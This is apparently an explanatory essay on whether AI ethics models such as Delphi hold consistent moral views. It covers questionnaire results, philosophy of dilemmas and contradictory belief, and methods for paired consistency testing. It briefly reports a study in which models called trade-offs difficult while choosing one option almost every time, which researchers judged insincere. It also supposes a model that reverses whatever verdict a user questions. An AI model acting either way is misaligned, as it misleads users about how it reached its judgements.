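Fraser and colleagues looked for a moral view in Delphi's answers by adapting three questionnaires that psychologists use with people. People rate each statement on a six- or seven-point scale, but Delphi could only agree, disagree or give a neutral response. The researchers therefore turned each statement into several prompts and added up the results.

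One questionnaire has 44 statements and measures how far a person bases morality on autonomy (personal rights and freedom), community or divinity (religion and purity). For each statement, the researchers wrote ten prompts, five about whether acts with a certain feature were right or wrong and five about whether that feature was relevant to morality. Delphi scored one point for each answer that someone who valued the concern would give, and half a point for a neutral answer.

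Another questionnaire covers five concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Half of it worked the same way. The other half consists of concrete statements such as "I am proud of my country's history". Delphi agreed with all of these and rejected almost all their direct negations. These answers were consistent but did not show which concerns mattered more, so the researchers added milder opposing statements, such as "Sometimes I am not proud of my country's history", and gave points for rejecting them.

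The third questionnaire measures two parts of utilitarianism, the belief that everyone's welfare matters equally (impartial beneficence) and the belief that one may harm somebody for the greater good (instrumental harm). The researchers turned each of the questionnaire's nine statements into a pair of prompts, one describing the act a utilitarian would favour and the other the failure to do it.

Delphi scored highest on autonomy, then divinity, then community, for both right and wrong acts. Care and fairness scored highest among the five concerns, and loyalty lowest. Delphi approved every act in the impartial beneficence prompts and none in the instrumental harm prompts. Fraser and colleagues point out that this profile resembles the known moral outlook of young, liberal, educated Westerners, the group that supplied most of Delphi's training labels.

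The perfect score for impartial beneficence is weaker evidence than it looks. One original statement says that a person is morally *required* to sacrifice a leg if that is the only way to save someone's life in an emergency. The prompt described the sacrifice without saying it was required. Delphi approved of the sacrifice but gave a neutral response to keeping the leg. Someone who thinks the sacrifice is heroic but optional would give the same answers, whereas a strict utilitarian would say that keeping the leg is wrong.

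### How consistent is "surprisingly consistent"?

Fraser and colleagues conclude that Delphi learned a "surprisingly consistent" ethical framework, with some exceptions. That description fits Delphi's profile of scores better than it fits the individual answers behind them. Delphi scored 10 out of 10 on prompts about acts that accord with the scriptures, but 3.5 out of 10 on prompts about religious traditions. The answers behind the 3.5 include a contradiction, although the gap between the two scores is not itself one.

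Delphi rejected the statement that an action "can never be wrong" if it is a religious tradition. It also rejected the same statement with "may" in place of "can never". It contradicted itself in the same way on the pair about the traditions of society. The first rejection scored no points and the second scored one. A consistent respondent would have scored two or none, so the total makes the contradiction look like moderate respect for religious tradition.

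A model can also score highly while giving conflicting answers. Delphi scored 8 out of 10 on prompts about betraying one's group, but its answers affirmed both that whether an act betrays one's group is the most important factor in moral judgement and that this factor should not influence moral judgement. Both claims can be true only if the first describes how people judge and the second describes how they ought to judge.

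The researchers combined several prompts to reduce the effect of wording, which is sensible when measuring emphasis. But the totals can stay steady even when the individual answers contradict each other. The results therefore support a stable ranking of concerns, but are much weaker evidence of logical consistency.

A ranking should also help to predict new verdicts. Fraser and colleagues tried this with short stories from earlier psychological studies.

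| Stories | Expected verdict | Delphi's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Switching a runaway trolley to kill one person instead of five | Wrong | "It's ok" |
| Pushing a man off a bridge to stop the trolley | Wrong | "It's not ok" |
| Eight other sacrifices of one person for the rest | Wrong | All eight wrong |
| Five disgusting but harmless acts, such as eating the family dog after a car killed it | Not wrong | All five wrong |
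| Sixteen breaches of convention, such as putting ketchup on a Caesar salad | Not wrong | Eleven wrong |

The expected verdicts in the first four rows follow from Delphi's questionnaire profile, and those in the last row come from human raters, who gave such breaches an average of 0.2 on a wrongness scale from 0 to 4. Delphi gave the expected verdict in 14 of the 31 stories. A cruder rule, that Delphi condemns whatever sounds violent, disgusting or odd, would have predicted 25 correctly. Such a rule is easy to invent after seeing the answers, and this one does not explain the questionnaire results. Still, it makes the profile look like a poor guide to Delphi's verdicts on stories.

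The ketchup verdicts result partly from Jiang and colleagues' choice to train Delphi on social conventions as well as morals. They cite psychologists who deny that there is a coherent distinction between the two. Delphi's "wrong" may therefore mean little more than "frowned upon". That would make it less strange to call a salad wrong, but Delphi's other verdicts would also reveal less about morality.

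### How someone can believe inconsistent things

Some philosophical accounts of belief allow for contradictions. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, holds that anything has beliefs if one can predict its behaviour reliably and extensively by treating it as a rational agent. The predictor works out what the agent ought to believe and want, given its situation, and expects it to act accordingly. The predictor starts by assuming that the agent has no contradictory beliefs, then relaxes that assumption as far as the evidence requires. When two beliefs conflict, there may be no fact about which one the agent really holds beyond which interpretation better predicts its behaviour.

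Dennett also remarks that language forces people to be more precise than their convictions are, as when a diner asks for some baked beans and the waiter asks how many. Similarly, Delphi had to answer a questionnaire item on whether betrayal is the *most* important factor in morality, even though it may have had no settled tendency on the matter. This could explain some odd combinations of answers. It is less helpful in explaining contradictory answers about "never wrong" and "may be wrong", because rejecting one of those sentences commits a speaker to the other.

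Delphi's verdicts change in predictable ways, which on Dennett's account counts in favour of its having a moral view. Jiang and colleagues tested it on 259 situations, many of which added details to a simple act, such as ignoring a phone call during a meeting. The added details moved its verdicts in the same direction as people's judgements every time, but the size of the shift matched in only 74.5% of cases.

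But Dennett also describes predicting a thing's behavior by assuming it will do what it was designed to do. People predict alarm clocks this way without attributing beliefs to them. Delphi's developers designed it to match crowdworkers' labels, and it usually does. Asking a crowdworker would probably be a better way to predict its next verdict than consulting its questionnaire profile. Dennett's standard is also rather easy to meet at its lower end, since he applies the intentional strategy to clams and thermostats.

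David Lewis explained contradictory beliefs differently in *Logic for Equivocators* (1982). He once believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. These cannot all be true. He thought the beliefs belonged to separate fragments, each consistent, and that different situations brought different fragments into use. In *Fragmented Models of Belief*, Egan (2021) describes the general phenomenon as having information available for some purposes but not others.

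Lewis treated contradictory stories in a similar way. In a postscript to *Truth in Fiction*, he warns that if readers drew conclusions from an inconsistent story as a whole, everything would be true in it, because a contradiction implies every statement. He says readers should instead extract consistent versions of the story and reason within those. Dividing a model's commitments into fragments would likewise protect the others from a contradiction. The contradiction can still be a fault, since *Fragmentation and the Preface Paradox* defends the core of the consistency requirement while rejecting the idea of a single unified set of beliefs.

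On this account, Delphi might have one fragment in which harming people for the greater good is wrong and another in which pulling the switch is acceptable. But Norby, in *Against fragmentation*, objects that talk of fragments does not usually refer to anything psychological, and so explains nothing. The objection is serious here because a researcher who assumes a new fragment whenever two answers conflict is only redescribing the conflict. Fragments would explain something if the researcher could predict which words bring which fragment into use. The two sentences about religious tradition share their subject and nearly all their words, so it is hard to see what would bring a different fragment into use for each.

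### Learning from an inconsistency

People can also try to resolve their contradictions. One way is what Richmond Campbell and Victor Kumar call moral consistency reasoning. A person notices, or hears from somebody else, that they have judged two similar cases differently. They look for a morally relevant difference between the cases, and if they find none, they feel pressure to change one of the judgements. Reflective equilibrium typically tests a judgement against a general principle, but consistency reasoning doesn't need one, so it describes more realistically how friends argue.

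Megan Phelps-Roper, for instance, grew up in the Westboro Baptist Church, which pickets funerals with signs condemning gay people. She left in 2012, after people she had met on Twitter pointed out inconsistencies in its teaching. They asked how the church could call for gay people to be put to death when Jesus had said that only someone without sin should cast the first stone. She had a moral view before she noticed this conflict, and noticing it helped change that view.

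The comparison with people only partly helps the defenders. It confirms that contradictions and a moral view can coexist, but one reason to be patient with people's contradictions is that they may respond when someone points them out. Delphi judges each query separately, so nobody can show it two of its own answers and ask it to choose. A general language model can compare its answers within a conversation, but if it merely apologises and reverses whichever verdict the user questioned, that is poor evidence of revision. It would be better evidence if the model applied the change to a third case, especially in a later conversation where nobody mentions the original conflict.

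### Many theories fit the same answers

A critic can accept all this and still object that Delphi's answers do not single out any particular moral view. Any finite list of verdicts fits many sets of principles. Contradictions make it harder to choose among them, because an interpreter's theory depends on which half of each contradiction they dismiss as a mistake.

The trolley stories raise a similar problem without a strict contradiction. Delphi approved of pulling the switch but disapproved of sacrificing one person for several in the other nine cases. Those nine verdicts suggest a flat rule against such sacrifices if the approval was a mistake. If it was correct, Delphi's verdicts may reflect a distinction between redirecting a threat and using someone's body to stop it, which many people draw and many philosophers defend. What Fraser and colleagues count as an inconsistency could then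 be part of a subtler view. Or Delphi may simply have treated the word "push" as more violent than "pull", as the researchers suggest.

Defenders can reply that human verdicts leave the same choices open. New cases can narrow these choices. Suppose that pulling a switch drops the man through a trapdoor into the trolley's path. A model that objects to using people's bodies should condemn this, while one that reacts to the word "push" may not. Rawls's preference for fewer principles would rule out some of the remaining choices, such as a separate principle for every case.

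This reply is a good defence of the claim that a model has a moral view, which may be no more definite than "harm matters more than loyalty". It is a weaker defence of the claim that the model has a moral theory. Rawls says that an explication, a set of principles that fits the judgements, is not a theory of what actually caused them, so finding one would not show that the model uses it.

### One view or many people's

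The other main objection is that a model trained on many people's judgements may repeat their views without having one of its own. We would then expect contradictions even if every contributor is consistent. Suppose three crowdworkers consider a false compliment about Ann's haircut.

| | Every lie is wrong | The compliment is a lie | The compliment is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
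| Worker 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Worker 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each worker's answers are consistent, but the majority's are inconsistent because its first two answers imply that the compliment is wrong. A model that learned the majority's answers would contradict itself, and its combination of answers would not be anybody's view. Fraser and colleagues expected this sort of effect from combining different annotators' labels.

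Delphi's developers compare its outputs to the World Values Survey, which reports moral opinions without endorsing them. A survey has no moral view of its own, so the comparison doesn't support the claim that Delphi has one.

A better reply is that people also get their morals from many others who disagree with each other, including parents, teachers and friends. A view absorbed from others is still a person's own if its parts have come to influence each other. The question for a model is whether that has happened. Suppose that 60% of a population accept both abortion and assisted dying, and the other 40% reject both. Each person would give matching answers, but a model that imitated a different person for each question would give mismatched answers nearly half the time.

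A model that always gave the majority's answer would accept both, and so look like a single person with a settled view. Delphi's steady profile is ambiguous in the same way, because its annotators were fairly alike. Of those who worked on the dataset that supplied most of its examples, 89% were white, 80% had at least some college education and two-thirds were under 40. Their majority opinions would probably produce a recognisable liberal profile whether or not Delphi had combined them into a view.

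Researchers could test whether Delphi has a connected moral view or a collection of separate opinions by training it to change its answer to one question, then checking its answers to related questions that the training did not mention. For example, if Delphi learned to condemn flattering lies, a connected view would lead it to judge flattering silences more harshly too, while separate opinions would leave that judgement unchanged.

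## The case that some moral inconsistency is justified

Some philosophers hold that conflicting moral answers are sometimes correct, because moral requirements can conflict. This goes further than saying that a model can contradict itself and still have a moral view, since each contradiction could still be a mistake. These philosophers mainly cite moral dilemmas as evidence.

Jean-Paul Sartre described a student in occupied France whose brother had died in the German offensive of 1940. The student wanted to join the Free French, but his mother lived with him and he was her one consolation. He believed he had a duty to go and a duty to stay. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* calls a case like this a genuine dilemma if the person ought to do each of two acts, can do either but not both, and neither requirement overrides the other. Plato's example of whether to return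 a borrowed weapon to an owner who has lost his mind doesn't qualify, because preventing harm plainly matters more than returning the weapon.

If Sartre's student faces a genuine dilemma about whether to leave his mother and join the Free French, an ethics model might be right to answer both that he must go and that he must not. Critics reply that no acceptable moral theory can allow genuine dilemmas, because they lead to contradictions.

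### How a dilemma becomes a contradiction

Let A be joining the Free French and B be staying with his mother. The obligations O(A) and O(B) conflict, but they produce a contradiction only with two more principles. Agglomeration combines two obligations into one, and the principle that "ought" implies "can" rules out obligations to do the impossible.

1. O(A). He ought to go.
2. O(B). He ought to stay.
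3. He cannot do both A and B.
4. O(A and B), from 1 and 2 by agglomeration.
5. If O(A and B), then he can do both, because "ought" implies "can".
6. Not O(A and B), from 3 and 5.

Steps 4 and 6 contradict each other, so anyone who believes in dilemmas has to reject one of the two principles. Bernard Williams, in *Ethical Consistency* (1965), rejected agglomeration. His reason, as Beirlaen (2011) recounts in *Ethical Consistency and the Logic of Ought*, was that people who know they are in such a conflict think they ought to do each thing, but not that they ought to do both. Williams saw no reason why "ought" should combine in this way when "can" does not. The student can go and can stay, but cannot do both.

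Williams also thought that moral conflicts resemble conflicts between desires more than conflicts between beliefs. Two conflicting beliefs cannot both be true, so finding the conflict is a reason to give one of them up. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Bernard Williams*, he held that people must regard conflicts of belief as eliminable, but need not regard moral conflicts the same way. In later work he blamed the assumption that they must on what he called the morality system, a particular modern picture of obligation. Fives (2024) explains that, on this picture, both principles together imply that Agamemnon, who had to sacrifice his daughter or abandon the war against Troy, faced no real dilemma, and that one of the two demands on him must have lapsed.

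Beirlaen would keep agglomeration wherever the person can meet both obligations, because ordinary reasoning relies on it. Someone who has promised to be at the gym at seven and at the airport at ten ought to do both. If both appointments are at seven, the person still has each obligation but has no obligation to do both.

A second derivation reaches a contradiction without agglomeration. If the student cannot do both, then staying means not going. Suppose that an obligation to do something is also an obligation to do whatever follows unavoidably from doing it. Then O(B) implies O(not A), an obligation not to go. But O(A) implies that O(not A) is false, by axiom D, the principle that no act is both obligatory and forbidden. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a stronger argument against dilemmas than the one Williams answered, and suggests that his influence may explain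 why philosophers have paid it less attention.

Believers in dilemmas usually reply by denying that obligations extend in this way, and they have some independent support. Someone can help a robbery victim only if there has been a robbery, but an obligation to help surely does not imply that the robbery ought to have happened. Axiom D is harder to deny, because it follows from two claims that look true by definition, that obligatory acts are permissible and that permissible acts are those that are not forbidden. *Moral Dilemmas and Consistency in Ethics* (1978) treats having to reject plausible principles like these as a problem for anyone who believes in dilemmas, and finds the usual reasons for believing in dilemmas insufficient.

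### Rules that could all be obeyed

Ruth Barcan Marcus, in *Moral Dilemmas and Consistency* (1980), argued that dilemmas do not show a moral code to be inconsistent. She defined a set of rules as consistent if there is some possible world in which people could obey all of them in all circumstances. Greenspan (1983) illustrates her view with a doctor who ought to save each of two patients in equal need but can save only one. In a world where such emergencies never coincided, doctors could always obey the rule to save each patient, so the rule is consistent and the conflict comes from the circumstances. Greenspan takes Marcus to deny that the doctor is merely unsure which patient to save.

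This is not much help to the doctor. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the same objection using a defence lawyer who must keep a client's confidences but must also tell the court if the client lies under oath. The lawyer could meet both duties in a world where clients never commit perjury, but that is no help when a client does. Marcus drew the practical conclusion that people should try to arrange their lives and institutions so that such conflicts arise less often. A hospital, for example, could keep a second doctor on call.

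Marcus's definition of consistency applies to rules, but an ethics model usually produces verdicts. "Keep your promises" and "protect people from harm" pass her test. "The student must go" and "the student must not go" fail it, because there is no possible world in which he does both. Her defence therefore covers a model's opposed verdicts only if they come from a rule, or a set of rules, that passes the test.

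Williams's account is similarly limited to conflicts that depend on circumstances. He redescribed Agamemnon's conflict, replacing "ought" and "ought not" with two obligations, to further the expedition and to refrain from killing his daughter. These compete only because a goddess is holding up the fleet. Williams set aside principles that nobody could follow together in any conceivable world, such as those of a man who thinks he ought to avoid all blood sports as such and ought to go foxhunting as such. He doubted that such cases raised any interesting questions of their own.

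Beirlaen considers when this kind of redescription would fail. Someone would have to be obliged both to do an act and not to do it, with no separate considerations behind the two obligations. Beirlaen thinks this could happen only if the obligations came from an authority, law or theory that explicitly contradicted itself. A self-contradicting ethics model might be such an authority, so a defender should be able to name what counts for the act and what counts against it before excusing the model's answers as a dilemma.

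### Several duties, one verdict

Another argument for dilemmas starts from the guilt people feel afterwards. Sartre's student would feel guilty for abandoning his mother if he left, and for abandoning the fight if he stayed. If guilt is appropriate only when somebody has done wrong, and it is appropriate whichever he chooses, then he does wrong either way.

Opponents say that this assumes what it is meant to prove. An army medic who amputates a soldier's leg without enough anaesthetic will feel intense regret, but has done nothing wrong. Perhaps the student should feel that kind of regret rather than guilt. *A Moral Argument Against Moral Dilemmas* (2013) adds that someone can owe an apology after doing the right thing. It accepts that some decisions are so hard that nobody could come through them undamaged, but denies that this shows every available choice was wrong.

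W. D. Ross had already offered a way to take both sides of a conflict seriously without accepting dilemmas. In *The Right and the Good* (1930), he distinguished prima facie duties from duty proper. A prima facie duty, such as keeping a promise or repaying a kindness, settles what to do if nothing else of moral importance is at stake. Duty proper is what a person ought to do, all things considered.

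Suppose someone has promised to meet a friend for coffee and passes a road accident on the way. There is a prima facie duty to keep walking and a prima facie duty to stop, but only stopping is a duty proper. This is compatible with axiom D, which concerns only duties proper. The promise still matters even though it is outweighed, and Ross thought the person should make it up to the friend in some way.

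Ross did not rank the duties in a fixed order. Preventing harm usually outweighs keeping a promise, but a very important promise can outweigh a slight harm. Even a fixed ranking would not settle every conflict, because a single duty can conflict with itself. In William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, a Nazi guard tells a mother to choose which of her two children will die, and says that both will die if she refuses. Philosophers who deny that there are genuine moral dilemmas usually answer that she ought to save one child or the other, but is not obliged to save either in particular. That answer seems more strained here than it does for a swimmer who can rescue only one of two strangers, because the mother's choice means handing over a child to be killed.

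On Ross's account, a model asked about Sartre's student should describe both duties and then either give one verdict or admit that it cannot tell which duty is stronger. Calling the same choice both "obligatory" and "forbidden" would be acceptable only as shorthand for the two prima facie duties, because at least one of those labels would be false as a final verdict.

Particularists, of whom Jonathan Dancy is the best known, give even less weight to general rules. Ross thought a promise is always a reason to do what was promised, even when other reasons outweigh it. Dancy denies that moral considerations always count in the same way. Having borrowed a book from someone is normally a reason to return it to them, but it may be no reason at all if they stole it from a library. If Dancy is right, a model might correctly judge that deception is wrong in a sales pitch but not at all wrong in planning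 a surprise party, without any simple rule covering both verdicts.

Particularism therefore weakens the argument that a model is inconsistent when it judges two broadly similar cases differently, but it does not justify different verdicts on the same case. Dancy accepts that two situations cannot differ morally unless they differ in some other way, so a particularist can still ask what difference between the cases accounts for the different verdicts.

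### Whether moral truths form a system

In *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?*, Queloz (2025) asks what moral conflict would mean for a model learning about morality. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, has suggested that true things are connected in a "relatively simple web of truth" that lies tend not to fit. If so, a model trained on incomplete and partly false data could in principle use these connections to fill gaps and find errors. Queloz calls truths systematic if they are consistent and support one another, so that some can be inferred from others.

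An example from the philosopher Nicholas Rescher shows how this helps. A three-by-three grid contains a single x. Suppose we know that the x is not in the first row, the third row, or the square where the second row meets the third column. If somebody deletes the fact that the x is not in the third column, we can recover it, because the x must be in the second row and the only third-column square in that row is ruled out. A detective relies on similar connections when a false alibi eventually conflicts with an established fact.

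Value pluralists deny that morality is connected in this way, and Queloz builds on their arguments. They hold that there are many distinct values, such as truthfulness and kindness, and that some of these inherently conflict. They also hold that these values have no common unit of measurement and that no general rule ranks them. A person can still have good reasons to put kindness first on a particular occasion, but nobody could have calculated this from the values of kindness and truthfulness.

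On the pluralist view, a conflict between two beliefs about values may show only that the person faces a dilemma or a trade-off, whereas a conflict between two beliefs about geography shows that at least one is mistaken. When one value prevails, the other still matters, and the person is left with regret, or with a reason to apologise or make amends.

Queloz concludes that seeking coherence helps a model correct its moral beliefs less than its beliefs about geography, and may introduce moral errors. Feng and colleagues, for instance, extracted moral requirements from a model's training data and filtered them for consistency. If the true requirements conflict, the filter removes some of what the model was supposed to learn.

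Developers can represent the conflicts instead. Value Kaleidoscope, a model by Sorensen and colleagues, generates a hundred considerations for a situation such as telling a lie to protect a friend's feelings. It discards the irrelevant and repetitive ones, scores the rest for relevance, and estimates whether each supports or opposes the act. Queloz thinks such a list can remind people of things they had overlooked. But the model learned from examples written by GPT-4, so its relevance scores largely reflect how likely GPT-4 was to mention a value. They don't measure how much that value should matter to the person making the choice, which Queloz argues only that person can determine.

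The pluralists' argument is more persuasive as a case for missing connections between values than for contradictory moral truths. Queloz describes a typical conflict as one where I ought to do something in light of one value and ought not to in light of another. Those two statements are consistent, just as a flat can be good for its location and bad for its size. The pluralists may well be right that a model can't work out from the value of honesty how much weight to give kindness, but it doesn't follow that an act can be both forbidden and not forbidden, all things considered.

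A model that gives both of those verdicts can still infer that one of them is false. Pluralism makes it harder to work out which, because the model's other moral beliefs may not favour either. Utilitarians would disagree, since they think one value, the general good, settles every conflict. They would expect that a model with enough facts about consequences could repair most of its moral beliefs.

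### Reasonable inconsistency

In *Position* (2026), a paper for the machine learning conference ICML, Stenseke, Kierans and colleagues challenge the assumption that language models should be morally consistent. They distinguish six notions of moral consistency and argue that inconsistency in each sense is sometimes justified and desirable. They still consider consistency a good default, and hold that a model may depart from it only when recognisable moral or contextual reasons justify doing so and those reasons are made transparent.

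A model might advise one family to tell a dying relative the truth and another family not to. If the second relative had asked not to be told, that is a recognisable reason for the difference, and stating it lets both families check whether it applies to them. If the model acts on this reason without stating it, its advice may be right but will look arbitrary. However, a model could also honestly report that it changed its verdict because one user wrote "push" and the other wrote "pull", and stating that reason would not make the change reasonable.

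In the dying relative example, the stated reason shows that the two pieces of advice were not logically inconsistent, rather than justifying an inconsistency, because they concern different situations and can both be correct. Reasons can also justify changing one's mind or giving different people different kinds of help, but they cannot make both halves of a contradiction true. The proposal from Stenseke and colleagues is therefore most useful when a tester has counted two answers as inconsistent because the cases looked alike.

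A tester still has to try the model's stated reason on a new case to check that it is the real reason. If the relative's wishes explain the different advice, then the model should advise telling the truth to a third relative who wants to know everything, even if the family would prefer silence.

Stenseke and colleagues also criticise recent benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) that treat moral consistency as an unqualified good. They call these benchmarks misguided and potentially counterproductive, and sketch a format that would allow legitimate inconsistency. The worry is reasonable, since training a model only to score well on consistency might teach it to ignore differences that matter. They favour what they call pluralistic and process-focused alignment, which roughly means that developers should allow for several moral outlooks and examine how a model reaches its answers.

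Some existing tests already have this emphasis. In *MoReBench*, Chiu and colleagues (2026) evaluate moral reasoning as well as outcomes, and include 150 examples that test whether a model can reason within each of five major ethical frameworks. They found that scores on mathematics, coding and science benchmarks did not predict how well models reasoned about morality, and that models favoured some frameworks over others. Such a test can show that a model reasons competently within several frameworks, but it would also need paired cases to show whether the model has good reasons for departing from its earlier verdicts.

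### Which contradictions this excuses

A sincere dilemma can explain why a model calls the same act both obligatory and forbidden, but it limits the model's other answers. If a model says that Sartre's student is forbidden to go, it must deny that going is permissible, even if it also says that he must go. There are eight ways to answer yes or no to "obligatory?", "forbidden?" and "permissible?". Three describe an ordinary obligation, an ordinary prohibition and an optional act, and "yes, yes, no" describes a dilemma. The other four are contradictions that a dilemma cannot justify.

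The right pattern of answers could still arise by accident, so a tester should also change the case. If the student's mother has died, he no longer has a duty to stay with her, and the model should now judge only that he must go. If it still judges going to be forbidden, his mother was not the reason for that verdict. A model that is merely uncertain should not give both verdicts, because uncertainty about which duty is stronger does not imply that neither is.

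A model's description of a choice as difficult is weak evidence of a dilemma. A media release from Harvard's Ash Center describes an experiment in which four models described tragic trade-offs as hard. All four then chose the same option in nearly 87% of the trials, usually favouring worker safety over goals such as environmental protection or vocational training. According to earlier research, people who are genuinely undecided choose roughly at random, and the researchers argue that the models' expressions of difficulty were insincere.

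That seems a little harsh, because a choice can have a clear answer and still involve a real loss, as the medic's does. But if the models reliably pick worker safety, then by their own choices it overrides the alternative, and these cases are not genuine dilemmas.

A moral dilemma does not justify judging the same act both forbidden and permissible, because someone in a dilemma is not permitted to neglect either duty. Nokhiz and colleagues describe a model that, reasoning as a utilitarian, treated equitable distribution as a strict obligation in one answer. In another, it said that favouring high-traffic branches might be morally justifiable because of the benefits, even though this would compromise equal access. If both answers concern the same circumstances, the model has imposed an obligation and also allowed that breaking it might be permissible.

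A defender could say that the first answer described only a prima facie duty. Ross's distinction would then remove the contradiction, but the word "strict" would be a mistake. A better defence is that the circumstances differed. Nokhiz and colleagues note that the models were adjusting to changing information about benefits, and a utilitarian should change a verdict when the benefits change. The contradiction remains only if the first answer meant that equitable distribution was obligatory regardless of the benefits of departing from it.

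None of these arguments justifies changing a verdict because of an irrelevant change in wording. Delphi classed torturing a cat "in secret" as wrong but classed it as acceptable "if others don't see it", although the new wording introduced no new duty, value or person. Even Queloz, who expects moral truths to conflict, does not defend this instability, and quotes Williams's remark that beliefs which change too often for internal reasons are not really beliefs, but "something like propositional moods".

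Random reversals are not justified even when the options are evenly balanced. A doctor who can save only one of two equally needy patients may face a tie, but that does not make it obligatory to save the first patient on Monday and forbidden on Tuesday. If opponents of dilemmas are right, the doctor may save either patient, and if Marcus is right, the doctor ought to save each. A model could defend either answer, but it should give the same one on both days.

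## Whether paired questions reveal the model or the wording

When a model gives contradictory answers about the same act, it may have made conflicting judgements, or it may have responded to something morally irrelevant, such as which answer word came first. A tester cannot tell which from the two answers alone, but can by asking more questions and varying one feature at a time.

### Building a paired test

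A paired test starts with one act in fixed circumstances. Suppose Ann asks Ben whether her new haircut suits her. Ben thinks it looks bad, nothing important depends on his reply, and he tells her it looks great. The tester puts the same description in front of each of these questions:

- Is it morally obligatory for Ben to tell Ann that the haircut looks great?
- Is it morally forbidden for Ben to tell her so?
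- Is it morally permissible for Ben to tell her so?

A vaguer question, such as "Is it forbidden to lie to a friend?", does not specify the circumstances, so answers based on different circumstances may not contradict each other.

The tester should ask each question in a new conversation. A model that sees all three together can make its answers match, which tests whether it can avoid an obvious contradiction but not whether its separate judgements agree. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) used this method in 1.35 million trials. Because answers vary, the tester should ask each question many times. The tester should also record "it depends" and refusals separately from "no".

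The tester then varies the form of the question, for instance by printing "no or yes" instead of "yes or no", or by labelling the answers A and B. These changes have to be independent of each other, because if every question about what is forbidden also listed "no" first, nobody could tell which feature had changed the answer.

The permissibility question matters most when a model labels an act both obligatory and forbidden, because those labels are consistent with a genuine dilemma only if the model also labels the act not permissible.

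### Where the "not" goes

"Ben is not obliged to lie" leaves Ben free to choose, while "Ben is obliged not to lie" forbids the lie. The two are easy to confuse in English because "must" and "has to" mean nearly the same thing, but "must not" forbids an act while "doesn't have to" means the act is unnecessary.

A tester who assumes that every act is either obligatory or forbidden will find contradictions that aren't there. If lying is optional for Ben, the correct answer to both "Is Ben obliged to lie?" and "Is Ben obliged not to lie?" is "no", even though it looks evasive.

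Datasets of reversed norms carry the same risk. *Analyzing Effects of Learning Downstream Tasks on Moral Bias* (Kiehne, Ljapunov and colleagues, 2024) uses one that turns ordinary norms into their opposites, such as "You must drink alcohol if you're pregnant". But someone who denies "You must not drink" is only committed to "You may drink", a much weaker claim than "You must drink". A sensible person might reject both "You must wear a hat indoors" and "You must not wear a hat indoors".

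"Approve" and "oppose", which Huang uses, leave a similar gap, since someone can do neither. "Forbidden" and "permissible" do not.

### Limits on the rates of "yes"

Let O, F and P be the shares of "yes" answers to the questions about what is obligatory, forbidden and permissible. If every answer is "yes" or "no", and the model's answers always describe an act that is obligatory, forbidden or optional, then:

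- P + F = 1
- O + F ≤ 1
- O ≤ P

The equation P + F = 1 follows from the definition of "permissible". The two inequalities also need axiom D, the principle that no act is both obligatory and forbidden. When the equation holds, the two inequalities are the same constraint, because 1 − F equals P. If the model sometimes replies "it depends", P + F can fall below 1 without contradiction. The tester should then check that the "yes" rates for "forbidden" and "permissible" add up to no more than 1, and that the "no" rates do too.

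Suppose a model answers "yes" to "obligatory?" 70% of the time (O = 0.7), to "forbidden?" 50% of the time (F = 0.5) and to "permissible?" 40% of the time (P = 0.4). These rates break all three constraints.

| Conflicting answers | Smallest possible share of pairs | Share if answers are independent |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" to both "obligatory?" and "forbidden?" | 0.7 + 0.5 − 1 = 20% | 0.7 × 0.5 = 35% |
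| "Yes" to "obligatory?", "no" to "permissible?" | 0.7 − 0.4 = 30% | 0.7 × 0.6 = 42% |
| Same answer to "forbidden?" and "permissible?" | 1 − 0.5 − 0.4 = 10% | 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 50% |

The 20% comes from pairing the answers so that as few as possible conflict. Out of 100 answers to each of the first two questions, 50 say that the act is forbidden and only 30 say that it is not obligatory. Even if the tester pairs all 30 with a "forbidden", the other 20 "forbidden" answers must each be paired with an "obligatory". The model answered in separate conversations, so nothing determines which answers belong together. Someone who asked both questions that way would get the conflict about 35% of the time.

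Moral dilemmas can excuse the conflicts in the first two rows but not those in the third. On the most charitable matching, 40% of the sets of three answers describe an obligation, 30% a prohibition and 20% a dilemma, while the remaining 10% are plain contradictions.

A model can also satisfy every constraint and still be unreliable. If it answers all three questions by tossing a coin, each rate is 0.5 and every constraint holds, yet half its pairs of answers about "forbidden" and "permissible" contradict each other. A tester should therefore also report how often the model repeats its own answer to the same question.

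Small samples can mislead as well. With 20 answers to each question, the standard error of O + F in the example is about 0.15, so an observed total of 1.2 could easily be due to chance. With 200 answers to each, the standard error is about 0.05, and chance is an unlikely explanation.

### Measuring the effect of a rewording

Two wordings of the same question should get "yes" equally often. Measuring a failure by squaring the difference between the two observed rates exaggerates it. Even if both true rates are 50%, two samples of 20 answers will rarely contain exactly the same number of "yes" answers, and squaring makes every chance difference positive.

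Oesterheld, who studies whether consistency can serve as a measure of skill at philosophy, uses a corrected estimate. Let x̄ and ȳ be the average answers to the two wordings, s²ₓ and s²ᵧ the sample variances, and n the number of answers to each wording:

estimate = (x̄ − ȳ)² − (s²ₓ + s²ᵧ) / n

The subtracted term is what random sampling adds on average, so the estimate is right on average. Suppose one wording gets 14 "yes" answers out of 20 and the other gets 10. The raw squared difference is 0.04 and the correction is about 0.024, which leaves an estimate of about 0.016. More than half of the raw figure was therefore expected noise. A single estimate can be negative, which is impossible for a real squared difference but harmless when averaged over many pairs. Oesterheld squares the difference instead of taking its absolute value because no unbiased estimate of the absolute value seems to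 exist.

A model that gives nearly every act the same score will hardly change its score when the wording changes. Oesterheld therefore divides the squared difference by the variance of the model's scores across the dataset. A squared difference of 0.01 becomes 0.1 if the variance is 0.1, but 1 if the variance is 0.01. A simple count of contradictions would reward a model that calls every act fine, whereas dividing by variance penalises it.

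Oesterheld points out that this creates a different loophole. A model can improve its result by giving more extreme scores, such as 0 and 1, which raises the variance without making it harder to be consistent.

### Preferring inaction and preferring "no"

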